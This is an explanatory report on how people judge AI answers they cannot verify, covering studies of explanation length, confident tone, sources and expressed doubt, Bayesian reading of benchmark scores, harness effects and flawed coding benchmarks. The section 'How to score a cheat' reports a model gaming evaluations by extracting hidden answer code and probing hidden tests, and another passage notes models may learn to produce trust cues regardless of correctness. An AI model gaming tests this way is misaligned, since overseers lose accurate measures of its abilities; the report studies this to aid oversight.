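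In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' default explanations. The models' internal confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well, scoring 0.75, 0.75 and 0.78. The participants scored 0.59, 0.60 and 0.59, only a little better than guessing. Their calibration error was also much larger than the models', and on the multiple-choice questions this was mainly because they were too confident in the answers. Part of that overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many on which the models were unsure, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. The choice of questions is less likely to explain why participants had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones, since the models' internal confidence did so much better on the same answers.

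In the second experiment, 179 other participants saw the answers with a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a short one 34, while the version without an explanation was a single sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". Participants were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident in those with long ones, whether the answers were right or wrong. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the data were about four times more likely if length made no difference to this ability than if it did.

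### A confident tone

Hosking and colleagues varied tone by adding a hidden instruction to each request. In one version they told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and in another they told it to be cautious and uncertain, as if it didn't know the topic. The answers were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from five models from 2023. Crowdworkers marked the factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rate. The table shows the share of answers each group marked as containing a factual error.

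| Hidden instruction on tone | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers contained factual errors about twice as often as the cautious ones, but the crowdworkers reported errors in them less than a third as often. The crowdworkers reported errors in cautious answers more than half as often as the researchers did, but in assertive answers less than a tenth as often. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong, which probably explains why they contained fewer errors.

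The crowdworkers had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, so they could have caught these errors. A confident tone seems to have made checking feel unnecessary. The error rates from the researchers' own ratings are less precise than they look in the table, because the researchers rated only 300 answers across five styles, or at most about 60 for each. They also expected certain results, and they acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. But these doubts apply mostly to the right-hand column, and the crowdworkers' ratings cover 1,500 answers.

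### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Explanations seem a better basis for judging an answer than length or tone, because readers can look for mistakes in the reasoning. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people answer factual and mathematical questions with ChatGPT. In the first round, ChatGPT's opening answer was wrong 13 times, and participants ended up agreeing with nine of those answers. Participants said explanations were important to their trust. They also looked for sources and grew suspicious when ChatGPT contradicted itself.

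The main experiment tested these features on 308 Americans. Each answered eight two-choice questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, and saw a reply from a fictional system called Theta. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly. Theta was right half the time, but participants didn't know this and received no feedback. Its replies came with or without a paragraph of explanation written by ChatGPT, and with or without three links to sources. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

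| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When people saw only the answers, they agreed more with wrong ones than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that people tend to guess wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Agreement with wrong answers (the false-positive rate, in the terms of the earlier example with two overseers) rose to 83%. Sources alone raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10.

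Whether sources or explanations work better depends on how often the system is right. In this experiment, participants answered 53% of questions correctly with sources alone and 48% with explanations alone. If people behaved the same way with a system that was right 90% of the time, those figures would be about 69% and 72%. Explanations would do better because people would accept more of the system's answers, right or wrong, and most of those answers would be right, though people would still accept most of its errors.

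Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link to a source. When participants did open one, they rejected 37% of Theta's wrong answers, compared with 24% when they didn't. This comparison can't show that reading the source caused the difference, since people who open links may be more careful anyway. Participants still accepted 63% of the wrong answers after opening a link, even though the sources were usually accurate. Some participants treated the presence of links as a sign of quality, and 29 wrote that they had rejected answers for having no links.

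Participants agreed with 70% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83% of those whose explanations were consistent. In the reply about Brazil, for example, Theta answered yes and then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. But Kim and colleagues hadn't planned the contradictions, and only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained one, so something else about those three questions might have made people agree less often.

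Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, removed that doubt by adding contradictions deliberately. They gave 604 Americans replies to the same questions, all with explanations and no sources. Half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones came with a contradictory explanation. Participants agreed with 85% of the consistent replies and 62% of the contradictory ones, and whether the answer was correct had no reliable effect. People evidently notice contradictions and act on them, at least in replies of about 100 words on everyday subjects.

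Three quarters of these participants had first watched a short video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The videos did not change how much people relied on Theta overall. But those who had seen the machine video reacted more strongly to contradictions, and their agreement fell from 87% to 57%. The researchers suggest that thinking of the system as a machine may make people more sceptical when something looks wrong.

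### Expressions of doubt

A system can also put its uncertainty into words. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested this on 404 Americans, who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI help. The other three saw replies from a fictional AI search engine, adapted from replies that Microsoft's Copilot gave in 2023. The control group saw replies that expressed no uncertainty. For another group, half of the replies opened with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For the last group, half opened with an impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The search engine was right on half of the questions. All participants could search the web.

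| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI, impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI, first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

People who saw first-person doubt agreed less with the AI and answered more questions correctly than the control group. The changes for impersonal doubt went in the same direction but were not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that first-person wording works better, because when the researchers compared the two wordings directly, they differed significantly only in how willing people were to use the system (2.91 out of 5 after first-person doubt and 3.36 after impersonal doubt).

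First-person doubt may have worked partly by making people warier of the whole system. In the impersonal group, people agreed with 85% of the replies that expressed no doubt and 71% of those that expressed doubt. In the first-person group, agreement fell only from 80% to 73%, which was not a significant drop. When the AI was wrong and expressed no doubt, people in the first-person group still answered correctly 44% of the time, compared with 33% in each of the other two groups with AI. The comments also fit this explanation, since 21% in the first-person group put the doubt down to the system's own limitations, compared with 7% in the impersonal group. More people in the impersonal group blamed a hard question or conflicting information.

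The doubt improved accuracy even though Kim and colleagues attached it to replies at random, so it gave participants no clue about which ones were wrong. It helped because the AI was right only half the time, while people without the AI got 74% right, mostly by searching the web. Under those conditions, almost anything that makes people rely less on the AI will help. The first-person group did report searching more often when a reply expressed doubt, for 34% of such replies compared with 23% of the others.

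With a better system, random doubt would do harm. People's accuracy rose by about 15 points when impersonal doubt accompanied a wrong reply and fell by about 12 when it accompanied a right one. At those rates, the harm outweighs the benefit once the system is right more than about 57% of the time. For first-person doubt, the break-even point is about 74%. Both figures are rough because they come from an exploratory analysis with wide margins of error.

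Expressions of doubt are more useful when they match the model's own confidence. Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording of answers as well as their length, starting them with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's confidence followed the wording closely. The researchers then kept only the ratings in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, to simulate a system that expresses doubt when its confidence is low. In these ratings, people's calibration was much closer to the model's, and they told right answers from wrong ones significantly better than participants who had read the default explanations.

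Yet matching the wording to the model's confidence did not help participants choose better answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, they could overrule the model after giving their estimate, but they went along with it 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. An accurate "I am not sure" can tell people that an answer is doubtful, but people who don't know the subject still have no better answer to give. Such wording is more useful to an overseer who can withhold an answer or pass it to an expert than to one who has to choose immediately.

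### Easy decisions and hard ones

The benefit of an explanation may depend on whether the reader could have answered without it. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) gave 200 people short biographies and asked them to pick the profession of the person described from a list of five, such as surgeon, physician or teacher. The screen showed a simple AI classifier's choice. For 97 participants, it also highlighted the words that had counted most for and against that choice.

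The researchers defined difficulty by how much people disagree when they have no AI help. If a is the share of people who pick the most popular profession for a biography, then

difficulty = 1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8

The score runs from 0, when everyone agrees, to 1, when votes are spread evenly and each of the five options gets 20%. A biography on which 92% of people agree scores 0.1, and one on which 47% agree scores about 0.66. Those were roughly the easiest and hardest of the 14 biographies that mattered for the results, all of which the classifier got wrong.

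On easy biographies, people who saw highlights agreed with the wrong choice less often than people who didn't. This advantage shrank as the biographies got harder, and on the hardest ones people with highlights agreed with the AI slightly more, though that reversal is only a trend. The overall decline in the advantage was statistically significant for agreement with the AI but not for the share of correct answers. With or without highlights, people did worse than when they had no AI, even on the easy biographies.

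Zhang and colleagues think that people need their own answer to check the AI's against. Suppose a biography plainly describes a surgeon, but the AI chooses "teacher" and highlights the word "school". A reader who knows the answer can see how the AI went wrong. But a reader torn between "professor" and "psychologist" may take the highlighted word "research" as a reason to believe the AI, because she has no answer of her own to compare with the AI's.

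In an earlier experiment, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduced overreliance on harder tasks when they made the AI's answer easy to verify. This seems to conflict with the biography result, but the two are compatible if explanations help by making answers easier to check. The earlier tasks were mazes, which become harder by becoming longer. Anyone who makes the effort can find the way through, and an explanation can reduce that effort. In a difficult biography, several professions remain plausible however long the reader looks, so there is no check for an explanation to make easier.

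This matters most when checking is impossible, because every decision is then a hard one in Zhang and colleagues' sense. A patient who reads a chatbot's reasons for choosing one drug over another has no diagnosis of her own to compare them with, so the reasons can reassure her but hardly help her catch an error. The experiment with Theta fits this account, since participants knew little about the questions, and seeing explanations made them agree with wrong answers more often. But the comparison is loose, because highlighted words from a simple classifier are very different from a chatbot's prose. Prose may contain a fact that the reader knows or can look up, which would make part of the answer checkable.

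### When a cue is a reasonable guide

Relying on a cue isn't always a mistake. Someone who can't check a proof has to go by something, and a cue is real evidence if it is more common among right answers than among wrong ones. The size of that difference determines how far the cue should move an overseer:

odds of being right, given the cue = odds beforehand × (share of right answers with the cue / share of wrong answers with the cue)

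If the two shares are equal, the fraction is 1 and the cue does not help people judge whether an answer is correct. Explanation length was such a cue in the second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, because the same answers came with both long and short explanations.

A cue can be strong evidence when it is present but weak evidence when it is absent, as with contradictions in Theta's replies. In the 2025 experiment, three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions and none of the twelve for right answers did, so a contradiction was a very good reason to reject an answer. But all of the right answers and three quarters of the wrong ones came with consistent explanations. If Theta was equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, a consistent explanation raised the chance that it was right only to 57% (1 / 1.75 ≈ 0.57). Participants who saw a wrong answer with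 an explanation and no sources still rated their confidence in their own answers at 5.5 out of 7 on average.

In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, contradictions were equally common in replies with right and wrong answers, so they couldn't help people tell which answers were right. They still led participants to reject right answers as well as wrong ones. This reaction was sensible, because two statements that contradict each other can't both be true, and outside the laboratory a careless explanation probably goes with a wrong answer more often than with a right one. Participants had no way of knowing that the researchers had removed this pattern from the experiment.

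People can also take a cue to mean the opposite of what it does, or miss a useful one. In Hosking and colleagues' study, the assertive answers had more factual errors than the cautious ones, but crowdworkers found fewer errors in them. The researchers also varied how complex the language was, and found factual errors in 18.6% of the answers in complex language and 25% of those in simple language. That difference is only about four answers in sixty, so it is slight evidence that complex language indicates fewer errors. The crowdworkers' own estimates hardly differed between the two.

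A cue loses its value when systems learn to produce it whether or not the answer is right. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time and gives a careful-looking explanation with 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 64 right ones and 8 wrong ones come with such an explanation, so a reader who sees one can be 89% confident that the answer is right. If a later version gives one with 95% of all its answers, right or wrong, she should be only 80% confident when she sees one. But she can't see from the screen that the cue has stopped working, and if she learned to trust it earlier, she will probably keep trusting it.

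These cues were easy to produce in the experiments. A one-sentence instruction made a model sound authoritative, and another made it write "I am sure" before any answer. To get explanations for wrong answers, Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT why the wrong answer was correct, and nine of the twelve explanations it wrote contained no contradiction. Models can also learn to produce the same features without such instructions if training on human ratings rewards them.

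Cues remain more reliable when they are harder to produce for a wrong answer than for a right one. A list of links is easy to produce for either, and chatbots have sometimes invented sources or attached real ones that don't support what they wrote. A page that supports a false claim is usually harder to find, so links are better evidence to someone who opens them than to someone who only notices them. In the Theta experiment the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so people who only noticed them had an unusually good reason to be reassured.

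An overseer can test a cue by taking questions with known answers and counting how often the cue appears with right and wrong replies. The count may be out of date as soon as the developer changes the system. A cue that works on these questions also may not work on questions nobody can check. A hesitant tone, for instance, might reliably mark wrong answers to trivia questions but be useless for judging proofs.

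## What a benchmark score says about a single answer

An overseer who cannot check an answer may still know how the system did on questions that somebody could check. A benchmark score of 80% does not necessarily mean that a particular answer has an 80% chance of being right. People may react to such a score in quite different ways, but it helps to work out first how much confidence it justifies.

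### Easy questions and hard ones

Suppose 70% of a benchmark's questions are easy and 30% are hard, and a system gets 95% of the easy ones right and 45% of the hard ones:

overall accuracy = 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.45 = 0.665 + 0.135 = 0.80

The 80% score is the average over all the questions, and it doesn't match the accuracy on either the easy or the hard ones. Someone with an easy question should be more than 80% confident in the answer, and someone with a hard one should expect the answer to be wrong slightly more often than right. Out of 100 answers, an average of 20 are wrong, and 16.5 of those come from the 30 hard questions.

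The headline score also depends on the mix of easy and hard questions. A user who brings 80% hard questions to the same system will find it right 55% of the time (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.45). People probably ask a disproportionate number of hard questions, since they can answer many of the easy ones themselves. But a question that is hard for a person may be easy for a model, so an overseer can't be sure which group a question belongs in from how hard it seems.

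Splitting the questions into narrower categories gives a more relevant score, but one based on fewer questions. If the 45% came from 1,000 hard questions, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way. If it came from 20 questions on exactly the user's topic, the margin is about 22 points.

*Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) found a much wider gap than the one in the example, using a realistic office task. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sorted 1,200 questions to the British Prime Minister into 21 policy topics, and Yorke compared its labels with those of human coders. Eight reasonable set-ups, which differed in such things as whether the instructions included examples, matched the human coders on 68.2% to 70.3% of questions, with no statistically significant differences between them. But on the 60 questions that the coders had filed under public lands, only 40 of the set-ups' 480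 labels matched, or about 8%. An official who assumed that the usual 70% applied to these questions would greatly overestimate how often the labels matched.

The set-ups also disagreed on about 24.3% of the questions, even though their overall scores were close. For 17.9%, the label matched the human coding under some set-ups but not others, so whether an answer counted as "right" depended on the choice of set-up, which the overall score doesn't show. The human labels are also judgments, and some mismatches may be the coders' mistakes. In one question, an MP asked for help for a women's refuge in financial trouble. The coders filed it under law and crime, while three set-ups chose social welfare, which seems equally defensible.

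### When a reviewer approves the answer

An overseer often has some evidence besides the track record, such as a colleague's opinion of the answer. Bayes' rule combines the two. For an answer that a reviewer has approved, it gives:

chance right = (prior × share of right answers approved) / (prior × share of right answers approved + (1 − prior) × share of wrong answers approved)

If the prior is 0.80 and the reviewer approves 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, the chance is

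(0.80 × 0.90) / (0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.60) = 0.72 / 0.84 ≈ 0.86

Out of 100 answers, this reviewer approves 72 right ones and 12 wrong ones. Her approval raises the chance that an answer is right only from 80% to about 86%, because she also approves most of the wrong answers. Her rejection is more informative. It lowers the chance to 50%, because she rejects 8 right answers and 8 wrong ones.

This is the odds formula for cues, rewritten with approval as the cue. A reviewer who approves 90% of right answers can approve at most about 19% of wrong ones if 95% of approved answers are to be right.

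The 86% is also an average over easy and hard questions. If the reviewer is equally good at both, the figures are:

| Questions | Chance right before review | After approval | After rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80% | 86% | 50% |
| Easy | 95% | 97% | 83% |
| Hard | 45% | 55% | 17% |

On an easy question, even an answer the reviewer rejects is probably right, so an overseer should accept it anyway if accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one. On a hard question, an approved answer is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. In practice, the reviewer is likely to be worse at judging hard questions, and if she approves 80% of the wrong answers to them, an approved answer has a 48% chance of being right.

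A second reviewer with the same error rates would raise the overall 86% to 90% if the two made their mistakes independently, but would add nothing if they always made the same ones. In Yorke's study, all eight set-ups gave the same label to 908 of 1,199 questions, and 191 of those labels differed from the human coding. The share of matches was therefore 79.0% when the set-ups were unanimous, compared with 69.6% overall. By a rough calculation from these figures, the set-ups were unanimous on about 86% of the questions that the standard set-up got right and 52% of those it got wrong. Agreement among all eight was therefore about as informative as the one mediocre reviewer above, presumably because they all ran on the same model and shared its mistakes.

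An organisation could raise its reported accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0%, without improving any answer, by leaving out the questions on which the set-ups disagreed.

A model's confidence can sometimes separate good answers from doubtful ones. Yorke tested a rule that sends an answer to a human if the model's probability for it is below 0.99. With the standard set-up, the rule flagged 36% of answers. The rest were right 83.6% of the time, which implies that the flagged ones were right only about 45% of the time. When the model had to write out its reasoning first, the same rule flagged only 0.9% of answers, too few to be useful. Yorke notes that the procedure may have read the probability before the model reached its final label. An overseer told only that "uncertain answers go to a human" can't know which version is in use.

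### Two scores for one model

These calculations take the system's accuracy as given, but a published score depends on how the test was run. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. The scores measure how efficiently the model uses its moves compared with people, not the share of games it solves.

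ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results under two harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the model each game and passes back its moves. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, which is how OpenAI designed the model to work.

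| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. The two headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best in each column and come from different effort settings.

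OpenAI had reported the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026), that model scored 13.3% on the benchmark's public games with the official harness and 38.3% with the two settings that Astra later used. The official harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew long. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra make OpenAI's explanation for the gap credible.

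Many readers saw a comparison that mixed the two harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces how Astra's 99.9% circulated beside Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW itself had printed the comparison. Under the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, still a very large improvement.

ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score because they have different uses. The Standard harness score is better for comparing companies' models under equal conditions, while the Provider Adapter score shows what a model can do with its maker's own tools. The second is probably more relevant to someone who uses Astra in a product with those tools. Neither score is a sensible starting estimate of how likely a model is to be right about tax law or a drug dose. ARC Prize cautions that the games have fixed rules and closed goals, and lack the complexity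 of the real world.

### How to score a cheat

The nonprofit METR rates advanced AI models by their 50% time horizon. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains, this is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that a model completes half the time, not how long the model can keep running. A model with an 11-hour horizon therefore fails about half of the tasks that take a person 11 hours.

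METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it slipped code into early submissions that revealed what the hidden tests would check. METR's resulting estimate depended almost entirely on how it counted these attempts.

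| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. Its standard method counts cheating as failure, which suits an overseer who wants the work done, because a program that passes by copying the expected answer may not work on anything else. But this method may understate what the model could have done without cheating. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, which made the interval too wide to be of much use. METR instead relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models.

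### When the marking is wrong

Automatic tests, like human reviewers, can reject right answers or accept wrong ones. This applies to SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of programming ability, which consists of 500 problems from open-source software projects. The model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the fix works.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems, mostly tests that require details missing from the problem description. For example, one test requires a function named "get_annotation", so a correct fix that uses another name fails.

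The 59.4% applies only to problems that were hard for o3, not to the whole benchmark. That is still about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%. A system that failed all of these and solved everything else would score about 84%, and the best reported score at the time was 80.9%. An overseer who took the missing 19 points as the share of programming problems that the best system couldn't solve would have been wrong, because the gap was largely due to flaws in the tests.

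OpenAI also found a reason scores might be too high. Every leading model it examined could reproduce parts of some problem descriptions or their official solutions, evidently from training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible to solve from the description alone. For one of them, its reasoning included a parameter that the task didn't call for but the software's release notes describe. The two errors affect scores in opposite directions, and nobody knows their net effect.

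A solution can also pass the tests without being good enough to use. METR (2026) found that project maintainers would reject about half of the solutions that had passed, even after allowing for inconsistency in the maintainers' own decisions. According to The Decoder, four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 contributions. If that proportion held everywhere, a score of 60% would mean that about 30% of the solutions were fit to use unchanged. This is only a rough guide, because the agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to respond to feedback as a human programmer would.

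OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. The best models had reached 80.3%, so if the estimate is right, they must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of those passes may be genuine, but the reviewers found that the tests for some tasks check too little, so incomplete fixes pass.

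### What a report of a score should state

Readers cannot tell from a benchmark's name exactly which questions a system answered. The research group Epoch AI uses only 484 of the 500 problems in its own runs of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it now labels "Flawed" (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*). *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) says an evaluation should specify the exact version of the system and the conditions under which it ran, including its settings, tools and computing budget. Few readers could work out all these details from a score in a press release.

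In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) propose a standard record to accompany each score. The record covers up to five levels: the family of benchmarks, any composite index, the benchmark itself, the subset of questions and the scoring rule. For instance, a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH" refers to accuracy on the advanced questions of a benchmark called MATH-500, as reported by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The subset matters most to someone judging a single answer, because it can distinguish the 95% from the 45%.

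The cards also flag four things about a score:

- whether the report gives the settings that someone would need to repeat the test, which for agents include the harness and any limits on their work;
- how fully the benchmark's documentation explains its purpose, scoring and limitations;
- whether the model's developer or an outsider reported the result;
- whether scores from different testers or set-ups are comparable.

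Reuel and colleagues applied the cards to about 100,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the scores lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. Of the combinations of model and benchmark, 98.2% had results from only one party. In about half of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold. The 96.5% figure depends on what the project's databases contain, so it may count a setting as missing when the developer disclosed it elsewhere. The threshold also ignores chance variation, which can easily produce such gaps on a small benchmark.

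A complete card would have made the mix-up over Astra's and Sol's scores easy to spot, but it doesn't guarantee a sound benchmark. SWE-bench Verified could have had one and still contained the flawed tests, and Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of completeness does not measure rigour. The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards*, a guide for general readers, advises treating a score as a claim and remembering that a blank means nobody reported a result, not a zero score.

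### What overseers need to know before anyone can call them biased

A researcher who says that people use AI advice badly must know what good use would have been. Consider an overseer who knows only that a system is right 80% of the time, cannot tell easy questions from hard ones, and for whom accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one. Her best policy is to accept everything, although a study of overreliance would record that as the worst possible result. If she learned which questions were hard, she should reject those answers and accept the others. This would raise her correct decisions from 80 in 100 to 83 on average, and even a perfectly rational overseer could not reach 100 with that information.

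Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) argue in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* that researchers can call a decision biased only if a rational person could have identified the best decision from the information participants had. They examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions from 2018 to 2021 and found that this standard applied to 39. All 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 gave participants enough information to identify the best decision, and 3 of those did so only in some conditions.

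Participants in a well-posed experiment must know what might be true, what they can do about it and how each result will be scored. They must also be able to work out how likely each possibility is once they have seen the AI's advice. Hullman and colleagues illustrate the last requirement with an imaginary study that fails to meet it. Participants decide whether to book flights, starting with $10 and losing $0.50 whenever they book a late flight or turn down a punctual one. An AI predicts whether each flight will be late, and participants are told that it is 80% accurate but not what share of flights run late.

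To see why this matters, suppose the AI correctly identifies 80% of late flights and 80% of punctual ones, and predicts that a certain flight will be late. If half of all flights run late, the prediction has an 80% chance of being right and the participant should turn the flight down. If only 10% run late, the chance of a delay is

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 0.31

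and she should book it against the AI's advice. The stated accuracy is the same in both cases, but the best decisions are opposite. The imaginary study also shows the AI's confidence in each prediction. Hullman and colleagues think this doesn't solve the problem, because participants can't tell exactly what the confidence figure takes into account.

The best decision also depends on the scoring. With equal penalties, participants should book whenever the chance of a delay is below 50%. Hullman and colleagues also give a version in which participants lose $1 for booking a late flight and earn $0.50 for booking a punctual one, while they lose $0.50 for turning down a punctual flight and earn $0.80 for turning down a late one. They should then book only if the chance of a delay is below about 36%. Someone who puts the chance at 40% should book in the first version and decline in the second.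 Only 7 of the 39 studies judged people's decisions by the same rule that determined their pay.

When participants do have all the information, researchers can ask where they go wrong. In the reviewer example, an overseer might start from a prior of 95% when the track record supports 80%, or misread the reviewer's verdict. She might read the verdict correctly but raise her estimate from 80% to 99% when the rule gives 86%. Or she might arrive at 86% and still reject an answer she would do better to accept. Each mistake needs a different remedy, and counting wrong decisions cannot show which one occurred.

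Hullman and colleagues argue for giving participants a base rate and a table of payoffs, even if overseers outside the laboratory get neither. Participants don't bring their real goals and beliefs into the laboratory, they say, so leaving out these details makes people guess at the task without making it more lifelike. They accept that less complete experiments can still show that one condition changed people's behaviour. For example, explanations made people agree more often with Theta's wrong answers. But those participants didn't know that Theta was right only half the time, so their agreement alone doesn't prove that they reasoned badly. The sample of studies predates ChatGPT, and newer experiments may do better.

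Some of the studies gave participants information that would have been enough to make the best decision if it had been correct. Most often, the researchers stated the model's accuracy on one set of questions and then showed participants a selection on which its accuracy was different. Participants who got feedback after each decision could notice the conflict, and then had to decide whether to believe the stated accuracy or the accuracy they had seen.

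## What people do when told or shown how accurate a system is

An overseer who is told one accuracy figure for a system and then sees a different one in practice must decide how much weight to give each. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports three experiments on this with 3,793 MTurk workers.

### A stated figure, then experience

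The participants predicted whether people at speed-dating events had wanted to see their partners again. For each of 40 dates, they made a prediction after reading a profile that included the person's ratings of the partner. They then saw a machine-learning model's prediction and could change their answer. The events were real, so the researchers knew the right answers.

In the first experiment, 1,994 participants saw the same model predictions for the same 40 speed dates. The researchers told four groups that the model's accuracy on a large set of speed daters was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, and gave a fifth group no figure. All four figures were true, because the researchers had built four models with those accuracies that made identical predictions for the 40 dates. Halfway through, participants learned how many of the first 20 dates they and the model had got right. The model's observed accuracy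 was 80% for everyone.

*How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) reports how often people followed a model before they received feedback. People given no accuracy figure ended up agreeing with the model about 75% of the time, and when they had first disagreed, they switched to its answer about 30% of the time. A stated accuracy of 60% or 70% made no difference, and one of 90% or 95% raised agreement only to about 80%. It looks as if participants registered only whether the figure was high, which fits the step better than the slope in Hsee's account of how people read numbers. A bonus of ten cents for each correct prediction had no significant effect.

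After the feedback, the model's stated accuracy still affected how often people switched to its answer, but much less. It explained 1.4% of the variation in switching, down from about 6% before the feedback.

The second experiment tested more extreme records. Its 757 participants were told that the model's accuracy was 60% or 90%, and later that it had got either 55% or 100% of the first 20 dates right. After a perfect record, people who had been told 90% still followed the model more than those who had been told 60%. After a record of 55%, the two groups no longer differed significantly.

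In the third experiment, 1,042 people were told that a model was 50% or 90% accurate and then saw a record of 55%, 80% or 100%. A better record made people follow the model more, whichever figure they had heard. Unlike in the second experiment, the stated figure still mattered even after a record of 55%. Yin and colleagues suspect that the gap between 60% and 90% in that earlier experiment had been too small to detect an effect. A poor record evidently weakens the effect of a stated figure a great deal, but it doesn't always cancel it.

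Suppose someone hears 90% and then sees the model get 11 out of 20 right. The researchers had tested their models on 500 speed daters, so if the 20 new dates are the same kind of question, she could pool the results:

(0.90 × 500 + 0.55 × 20) / 520 = 461 / 520 ≈ 0.89

On that assumption, the poor record should hardly change her mind. But a model that is right 90% of the time would get 11 or fewer out of 20 less than once in 10,000 attempts. She should therefore suspect that the stated figure doesn't apply to her questions, in which case the 20 answers are the better guide. She should react less to a smaller shortfall, since a model that is right 80% of the time will get 14 or fewer out of 20 about one time in five. Yin and colleagues worry that people will give up on an accurate model after an unlucky start.

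### What people take a percentage to mean

Most people understand the basic idea of an accuracy figure. In the user study behind *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to people without technical training, almost all participants understood accuracy for a system that sorts cases into categories, and they took it as a warning that the system makes mistakes. But many had trouble with the margin of error, which is how far off a system's numerical estimates tend to be.

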